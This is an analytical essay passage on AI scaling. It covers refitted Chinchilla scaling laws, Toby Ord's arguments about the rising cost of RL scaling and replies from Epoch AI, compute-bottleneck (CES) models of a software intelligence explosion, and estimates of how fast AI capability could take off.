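N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and a finite amount of training, and together they make up the reducible loss.

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget C can only enlarge the model by cutting the data. At the best split, a 1% change in either direction gains as much from one penalty as it loses on the other:

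α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The ratio between the penalties therefore stays fixed as budgets grow, which means that N^α and D^β grow by the same factor. Combining this with ND = C/6 gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting either one back into its penalty gives

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in one of the original paper's charts and refitted the equation. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, the model they built to test their results. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. A member of the original team confirmed that the errors arose because the fitting program had stopped too early.

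The corrected exponents are α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which make αβ/(α+β) equal to 0.178. Since 10^(−0.178) is 0.66, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. (The original constants give 30%.) Removing a third of what remains takes another factor of ten. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and starting from there the refitted equation gives:

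| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 10× | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100× | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000× | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 13.9%. Ten times the compute raises that to 14.6%, and unlimited compute would raise it only to 16.2%. If training compute grows 5× a year, reducible loss falls by a quarter each year. If algorithmic progress is included, effective compute grows 15× a year and reducible loss falls by 38% each year.

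The lower rows are uncertain because the standard error on E is 0.03. By 1,000×, the uncertainty about the floor is nearly as large as the loss that remains above it. The advice to grow models and data together has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it under various changes to the method. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A developer who expects heavy use may train a smaller model for longer, accepting a higher loss for the same training compute because the model is cheaper to run.

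### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Other uses of computers have followed a similar pattern for decades. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles records of performance and computing power in five fields and estimates how much performance changed with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Field | Measure | Change per tenfold compute | Variation explained |
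| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, 1957 to 2019 | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% |
| Go, since 1990 | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | Average error | −0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to real structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | Share of wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85% |

Weather forecasting shows how much compute steady gains can take. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Part of the reason is that halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. Chess has a similar problem, because the number of positions to examine multiplies with every extra move a program looks ahead.

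The chess estimate is the most convincing. It rests on 31 observations over six decades, and the engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had independently estimated a gain of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed. The protein estimate has only five data points. The oil estimate uses data from one company, BP, because Thompson and colleagues dropped three others whose data were thin or implausible. It also requires separating two large trends that nearly cancel. BP's computers became about 200,000 times as powerful from 1999 to 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase should have added about 230 points to its success rate. Over the same years, the exhaustion of easy sites should have subtracted about 290.

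The "variation explained" also overstates the effect of compute. Compute and algorithms improved together, so a regression on compute alone includes some of the effect of better software, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a test in which a modern chess program reached Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue, which reached that level years after 1994, used far more hardware. Their evidence that compute causes the gains comes from experiments by engineers in each field, such as running a forecast for two hours instead of one to see whether it improves.

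These systems improved steadily because compute grew exponentially, which was affordable because chips kept getting cheaper. Thompson and colleagues warn that if computing power stops getting cheaper, each further improvement will require multiplying spending as well as compute.

### Ord on the price of scaling

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made this view the center of a series of essays on AI. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord starts from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. In computer science, a method whose compute needs rise with the 20th power of the quality wanted would normally count as a failure. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were both clear improvements, but each used roughly 70 times as much compute as its predecessor.

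Ord adds that the Chinchilla results look worse still, since their curve flattens faster than a power law. That is true of total loss, because it can't fall below a floor, E. Under the refitted equation, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.974, because the floor is 1.82. Halving only the reducible part, the loss above the floor, takes about 49 times the compute. A halving can therefore take 49 times the compute, take a million times the compute, or be impossible, depending largely on what one subtracts first. If E really is the unpredictability of text, subtracting it seems right, since no model could remove that part of the loss.

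He also argues that algorithmic progress doesn't change this conclusion, because better algorithms cut the compute needed by a constant factor, and the next improvement still takes exponentially more compute. Work by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues on innovations that help more at larger scale weakens this point. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, then switching to it changed the exponent as well as the constant.

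Ord's complaint is about how much AI improves per unit of resources, not how quickly it has improved. He grants that practical and financial benefits could grow much faster than the technical measures. He thinks scaling worked anyway because developers initially spent so little that they could multiply their spending many times before it became a serious expense.

### A millionfold increase that cost almost nothing

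Ord's most pointed example is reinforcement learning (RL), the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) relies mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much RL training raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL training. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar trend, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training.

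To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute helps about as much as 100 times more training compute. Each new GPT generation took about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, an equivalent step through RL alone would take about a million times as much RL compute.

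A plausible reason for such poor returns is that a model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, while in RL it may produce thousands of tokens before learning only whether the answer was right. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

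RL was still a bargain at first, because it began as a tiny share of training. Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit and RL costs r, for a total of 1 + r. Raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 9% to the total, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 82%. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 and the one after that by 9.2, though each buys about the same gain in score as the earlier ones. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already scaled RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase from r = 1 would multiply the whole bill by about 500,000. (Ord rounds this to a million.)

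A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 reached r = 1 in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. An earlier version of Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) allowed for one more cheap tenfold increase, and the November version allowed for one or two.

RL also increases what developers pay each time someone uses a model, because much of its benefit comes from teaching models to use long chains of reasoning. In one comparison, these chains were about 30 times as long as before.

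### The 2026 forecast and Epoch AI's reply

Ord updated his forecast in a February 2026 forum discussion, Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). He expected compute scaling to matter roughly half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020. He expected an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later rather than in 2026, so rapid progress during 2026 is not much of a test of his forecast. RL could still grow about tenfold before matching pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again, since developers had been able to afford a pretraining run for GPT-4.5 ten times the size of GPT-4's. He also allowed that a new kind of scaling might take over when the present ones run out, as successive technologies did for Moore's law.

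He also worried that benchmark scores may overstate improvement on tasks whose answers are hard to check. RL works best where answers are easy to check, and benchmarks are easiest to write for those same tasks.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million that December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5× to 10× a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. The estimate may be too favorable, since small models trained to imitate larger ones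 tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

The reply also questions the RL slope itself. Ord estimated it from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes originally had no numbers, and OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total cost. In one study at much smaller scale, a better RL algorithm more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would cut the increase in RL compute needed for a GPT-sized step from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand, which would still be unaffordable for anyone starting from r = 1.

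More fundamentally, the exchange rate applies only to tasks a model can already do by thinking longer. Epoch AI notes that RL also makes some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference.

Research on RL scaling laws partly supports Ord. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that performance follows an S-curve toward a ceiling, which was a score of about 0.65 in one experiment. A power law fitted to most of the same run wrongly predicted an eventual score of 1.0. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) counters that the plateau usually appears only at compute levels beyond most training budgets. Below those levels, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits performance well, but its predictions were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute used for the fit. They were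 less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter a great deal

The main objection to the whole argument is that people use models for what they can do, and a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in ability. For example, Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The refitted equation gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, which is only 1.3% lower, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

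Pretraining loss also predicts how well a model performs after further training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss consistently performed better after the same amount of RL, and that this relationship grew stronger as RL compute increased. The benefit of a small improvement in loss can therefore appear mainly after further training.

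Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a mechanism for the mismatch between small technical gains and large practical ones. Suppose a task has many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is p^t. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the longest task the model can do:

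H = ln(s)/ln(p).

For s = 50%, a model that is right 99% of the time can manage about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can manage 693. On a test of single steps, the second model scores only 0.9 percentage points higher. If H starts at one step and doubles every period, single-step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Gains on a single-step benchmark would therefore shrink toward zero while the length of task the model could manage kept doubling.

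Their experiment removed the need for knowledge or planning. Models only had to look up numbers in a given list and keep a running total. Nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, when at a constant 99% accuracy per step it would have taken 69. Accuracy dropped partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made models more likely to make new ones. Reasoning before answering fixed this effect, though larger size did not. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

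The formula's constant error rate is therefore only a first approximation. Ord has used the same assumption for AI agents, but in the Tremlett and Ord discussion he says later work by Gus Hamilton showed that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Hamilton's and METR's estimates of the length of task that models complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20, so extrapolating to high reliability is still guesswork.

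Compounding explains only part of the growth in task length. If errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, ten times the compute would cut them by a third and lengthen tasks by only about 1.5×. With effective compute growing 15× a year, task length would double every 17 months. But Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Qwen models implies that tasks lengthen 2.8× with each tenfold increase in compute, and task length has historically doubled about every seven months. Compounding turns diminishing returns into exponential growth, but for growth to have been this fast, errors on real tasks must also have fallen faster than loss.

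### One record on three scales

Thompson and colleagues' chess result shows how much depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings are defined so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, counting a draw as half a win. Take two equally matched programs, and give one of them more compute at 242 points per factor of ten:

| Compute advantage | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
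| None | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10× | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100× | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000× | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

As compute grows exponentially, the Elo lead rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially and the expected score levels off. All three columns describe the same games, so the phrase "exponential inputs for linear gains" reflects the choice of Elo as the measure as much as the way chess programs improve.

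Some scales of ability even rule out diminishing returns to compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes "intrinsic performance", which rates an RL agent by the least training compute needed to match it. By definition, doubling the compute of an efficiently trained agent doubles its intrinsic performance. Effective compute has the same property as a measure of ability. It is useful for comparing models, but its exponential growth can't be evidence that ability is exploding.

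A scale can settle the matter only if its units mean something outside the test. Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index don't by themselves, though one could compare them with the spread of human ability. METR's time horizon is attractive because it uses hours of human work, which do have meaning outside the test. In the forum discussion, Ben West observed that at a constant wage, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, which can't justify more than twice the compute. West thought this too simple, and there are good reasons to agree. A model that completes a whole project may replace a worker, while one that completes half of it only assists. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem when a $100 query gets nowhere. With thresholds like these, value can rise suddenly even when every technical measure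 rises slowly.

The relevant measure of takeoff is the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, and logarithmic returns on that measure are compatible with a fast takeoff. Davidson's gap is already based on logarithmic returns. If the tasks between 20% and 100% are spread evenly over 4 OOMs of effective compute, each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points. The 3.3-year takeoff at today's speed is then a steady gain of 24 points a year. That pace continues only if developers can keep paying for larger training runs. With the cost of frontier runs rising 3.5× a year, the largest run would cost about 60 times as much at the end of those 3.3 years as at the start.

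## The view that AI research can speed up without faster compute growth

Paying 60 times as much for the largest training run is necessary only if AI can't become more capable without larger runs. Better algorithms also raise effective compute, and developing them doesn't require new chip factories. If AI systems took over that work, effective compute might grow much faster while the compute stock stayed the same. The main objection is that finding better algorithms requires experiments that run on chips.

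### What evolution did with a fourfold larger brain

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast this as a question about returns on investment, asking whether each improvement an AI makes to itself is big enough to make the next one possible.

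An AI takeoff might fizzle because performance often rises only with the logarithm of compute, so an AI that reinvests its gains gets less back each time. Yudkowsky responds by citing the fossil record, which shows that hominid brains took about five million years to grow fourfold, roughly the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. If intelligence always needed exponentially more hardware, he argues, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken something like a hundredfold increase. He concludes that most of the gain must have come from better algorithms in the brain.

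The brain's energy use supports a second inference, that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. The human brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation made it more efficient, a smaller brain could have done the same thinking, leaving more energy for, say, the immune system, but brains grew instead. The brain also uses little power in absolute terms. A resting adult burns roughly 100 watts, about 20 of them in the brain, while a single H100 can draw 700.

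If the gains come from software, they could arrive quickly, because an AI can change its code in hours, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Small, frequent improvements could also compound, just as an investment that returns 0.1% an hour, compounded hourly, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year.

Yudkowsky concedes that the fourfold figure is weak evidence of how large the returns are. Difficult childbirth may have limited head size, for example, and part of humanity's advantage comes from language, which lets many brains build on each other's work.

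A bigger difficulty is that current methods need far more compute than brains seem to. Forethought estimates that if the first AI able to automate AI research took 10²⁸ FLOP to train, its training would still be about four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. That puts a person's learning at around 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took 500 times that.

Evolution's experiments also took a lot of compute. Five million years is about 250,000 generations of 20 years. With only 10,000 brains in each generation, evolution tested 2.5 billion of them. At 10²⁴ FLOP each, that comes to 2.5 × 10³³ FLOP, or five million Grok 4 training runs. This is a crude count, and Yudkowsky would reply that evolution searches blindly while engineers can work out why a design failed. Even so, it shows why the brain is only weak evidence that researchers could find much more efficient algorithms with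 few experiments, though it is good evidence that such algorithms exist.

### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Forethought's model of such an explosion starts when a developer can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The model keeps compute constant from then on.

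Software progress then jumps to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. Forethought based this range on surveys of AI researchers, a list of what such systems could do, and a simple formula for research output. The speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labor because experiments still need chips and because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

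What happens after the jump depends on whether better software makes further improvements come faster. Let S be the level of software, L the research labor, and C the experiment compute. Forethought assumes

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ.

As in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and λ measures the returns to more research effort. The new parameter, α, is labor's share in research. Since AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, L rises in proportion to S. Substituting that in and dividing by S gives

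growth rate of S ∝ S^(λα − β).

Progress speeds up if r = λα/β is greater than 1. Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and puts the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%.

At the median, progress accelerates slowly. If λα is 0.5, β is about 0.42, and each doubling of software efficiency takes 94% as long as the one before. The growth rate doubles only after 12 doublings, when software is 4,000 times as efficient. Most of the early speed therefore comes from the initial jump. Progress also has to slow eventually, because Forethought assumes that software can improve by only 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

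Across many random draws, the model gives about a 60% chance that three years of AI progress would fit into one year or less, and about a 20% chance that ten years would. Forethought credits half of recent progress to software, so three years of total progress means six years of software progress. A steady eightfold speed-up would be enough to fit that into one year, even with r at exactly 1. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says not to trust the exact numbers. The model's most important assumption for the compute debate is that enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips, which follows from multiplying labor and compute together in the equation.

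### The ceiling on research speed

Many economists would drop that assumption. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson states the objection using the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, a standard formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute, L is research labor, and α is now the weight on compute. ρ describes how well compute and labor can replace each other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the multiplicative one that Forethought used. When ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can raise Y.

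Set K, L and Y to 1 today, then hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the labor term disappears. What remains is

maximum Y = α^(1/ρ).

With equal weights, α is one half and the maximum is 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace, and at ρ = −0.5 it is 2², or 4 times. Without more chips, neither more AI researchers nor smarter ones could push research past these limits.

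The table adds the pace the same formula gives for 900 times today's labor, counting 30 copies at 30 times human speed as 900 workers. It also gives the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labor rises when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 900× labor | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
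| 0 | 1.00 | 30× | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8× | 5.7× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7× | 4× |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0× | 2× |

Forethought's median speed-up of 8 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.25, which would cap the speed-up at 16. But duplicated work among parallel researchers could also produce a speed-up of 8, with no cap.

The ceiling also depends heavily on α, which Davidson treats as less important. Ho and Whitfill estimated a compute weight of about a third for OpenAI. With α at one third, the ceiling rises from 32 to 243 at ρ = −0.2 and from 4 to 9 at ρ = −0.5.

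Research progress slows after reaching the ceiling, because ideas keep getting harder to find and extra labor can no longer offset that. In Forethought's equation, the growth rate of software would then fall as S^(−β), so a software explosion limited by compute would be a burst followed by a slowdown.

### Evidence on how well labor replaces compute

Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to about 100. One study of American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution at 0.7, which implies a ceiling of 5 or 6. Epoch AI researchers cited that study to argue that a software explosion would stall before efficiency rose tenfold.

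Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that these figures apply to AI research. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers but not the effect of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI researchers might invent such ways of working in days or weeks.

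He also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, and optimize every part of the software, so he doubts the maximum speed-up could be less than 10. This argument rests on his judgment and conversations with AI researchers, and someone who finds a maximum of 5 believable has no reason to change their mind.

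Davidson gives more weight to the point that AI might be improved in several ways, such as extrapolating from small experiments or improving the software around a model. Developers need only one that works without compute-heavy experiments, so the objection holds only if a shortage of compute blocks all of them.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research directly. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers, labs bought more compute per employee. If compute and researchers substitute easily, compute per employee should respond strongly to the change in relative price. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which would mean that a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on research speed.

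They then repeated the estimate on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. On this assumption, a developer's useful compute is the number of such experiments it can run, which is its research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

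The second estimate deserves very little weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they warn that it could make the result badly wrong. It also means the regression uses training compute to explain a quantity they calculated from training compute. The first estimate has a different problem, which is that chips were getting cheaper while investors were putting large sums into AI, and the money alone would have raised compute per researcher.

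Nobody has a good measurement of ρ for AI research. Davidson, who finds the bottleneck objection unconvincing, has a best guess of between −0.2 and 0, where bottlenecks matter little until research labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. He still gave a wide range, 10% to 40%, for the chance that effective training compute could rise by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

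### Whether large advances need large experiments

A developer with fixed compute can still run more experiments if better algorithms let each one use less compute. This helps only if small experiments can show what will work in large models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI, describes a University of Chicago team's study of past algorithmic advances. The team separated compute-independent advances, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly or only in large models.

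The team trained a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured how much more compute it would have needed to reach the same loss without each advance. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of about 3.5×. Josephson estimates from the literature that compute-dependent advances such as the transformer gave gains of 10× to 50× or more at large scale, and account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would be limited mostly to the smaller improvements.

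A reply beneath Josephson's post disputes this. The three largest advances in the study are the transformer, mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) and multi-query attention (which saves memory when a model runs). Researchers first found all three with training runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed could complete such a run in about seven hours, and Grok 4 used 50 million times as much compute. Researchers can discover an advance at small scale even if it brings larger gains at larger scale, provided they can predict how the gains will grow. OpenAI, for instance, forecast GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller.

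The reply also points out that the team tested only one advance it classed as compute-dependent, multi-query attention, and tested whether it lowered loss, which isn't its purpose. The experiments therefore confirm that some techniques work at small scale but provide almost no evidence about the others. The critic has the stronger argument about where researchers discovered these ideas, but three famous successes provide little evidence about the many ideas that looked good in small models and failed in large ones.

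Davidson similarly argues that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. It fell because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Josephson answers that "small" experiments at leading labs have also grown, and now run on dozens or hundreds of H100s.

Even if small experiments are enough to find an idea, developers may need large runs to benefit from it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an extreme case. Suppose capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. Beyond that point they add nothing until T grows, so a software explosion on fixed chips would keep improving algorithms without producing better models. Past data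 would look much the same under this rule as it would if better algorithms helped at any scale, because T was always growing.

They also give a reason why this case may be too pessimistic. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers with fixed compute would have looked for other kinds of algorithms, as academics with few chips already do. Export controls left DeepSeek short of the best chips, and it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But according to Josephson, the techniques that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

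Everyone in this exchange thinks chips matter. The critic of Josephson's post estimates that cutting a lab's compute fivefold would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 with human researchers and 3.5 with automated ones. The slowdown is greater with automation because the lab needs chips to run its researchers as well as their experiments. A fully automated lab could still move much faster than a human one, even though it would be more sensitive to changes in compute.

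### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Models that count researchers as a single quantity imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this odd result by separating the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of such work that each chip can do. If each chip can do more work but AI can't do new tasks, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. If AI can do more tasks but each chip can't do more work, the same chips are spread over more tasks.

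An explosion needs a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency, meaning that doubling all the research done so far would more than double what each kind of progress allows. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast it improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion happens.

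The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so anyone who thinks ρ is well below zero should put the probability lower than 49%.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their test multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates without extra inputs if the product is above 1:

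- how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research inputs, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- how much each additional ECI point raises research productivity, which is the least certain of the three;
- how many ECI points come from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

The middle quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per ECI point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which makes the product 0.56. The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold for the product to pass the threshold of 1.

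This result depends on uncertain estimates. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve 10× a year when later training stages are counted. Using that figure and leaving the rest unchanged raises the product to about 1.2, enough for an explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4× to 2×. With a twofold gain, the product stays below 0.6 even if algorithms improve 10× a year.

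The strength of the feedback can also change. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double, so progress would speed up briefly and then stall.

METR saw something like this when it had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests that agents do best where testing an idea is cheap, as with prompts and the software around a model. Pre-training is harder for them because learning whether a change will work at scale is expensive. If that is right, a shortage of AI research skill and a shortage of compute are partly the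 same problem.

A METR research note (2026) summarizes the views of two of the economics paper's authors on this debate. They think shortages of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments could each end an acceleration early, as could AI skills that apply only to certain algorithms. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

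### How much of a fast takeoff comes from new chips

The scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* allows a direct comparison between more chips and better AI researchers. Besides the square-root effect of research compute, by which four times the compute doubles the pace, its model has better AI making research more productive:

dF/dt ∝ 10^F × (research compute)^½.

F is capability on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, so for the same compute, research is ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0. With compute doubling every six months, the transition takes 18 months, including about 15 for the first half of the scale.

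Solving the same equation with other rates of compute growth shows what each cause contributes:

| Compute doubles every | Does better AI speed up research? | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | yes | 13 months |
| 6 months | yes | 18 months |
| never | yes | 32 months |
| 6 months | no | 30 months |
| never | no | 81 months |

In this model, a fast takeoff doesn't require faster compute growth, and doubling the growth rate shortens takeoff by only about five months. Freezing compute adds 14 months to takeoff, about as much as removing the help that better AI provides. Even with no new chips, takeoff would take less than three years and would still accelerate, with the second half of the scale taking under eight months.

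The tenfold gain in research productivity and the square root are both assumptions of the scenario, and the equation sets no limit on what better researchers can do with the chips they have. If research speed could rise only fourfold on fixed compute, as in the CES formula at ρ = −0.5, the tenfold gain would require more chips, and takeoff would take longer than 32 months.

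## How much ability a tenfold increase in compute buys

All three views allow progress to be measured in tenfold increases in effective compute, but they differ on how much ability each increase adds. Growth at today's rate would bring a fast takeoff if each increase turns an average programmer into an excellent one, but it would matter much less if each takes a few percent off the time a job requires.

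In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute gives a developer AI that is about 1.2 standard deviations better within a human profession, with three times as many copies running at 1.25 times the speed. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people are spread around the average. If ability follows a bell curve, someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone two SDs above is better than 98%.

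Greenblatt's median guess is that AI would advance by 6 OOMs in the first year after it took over all AI research, or about five years of progress at the recent rate of 15× a year. Greenblatt assumes that the year begins with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. It would end with about 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed, each roughly 6 SDs better than the best people. Greenblatt calls the post speculative and says the 1.2 SD figure really means "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

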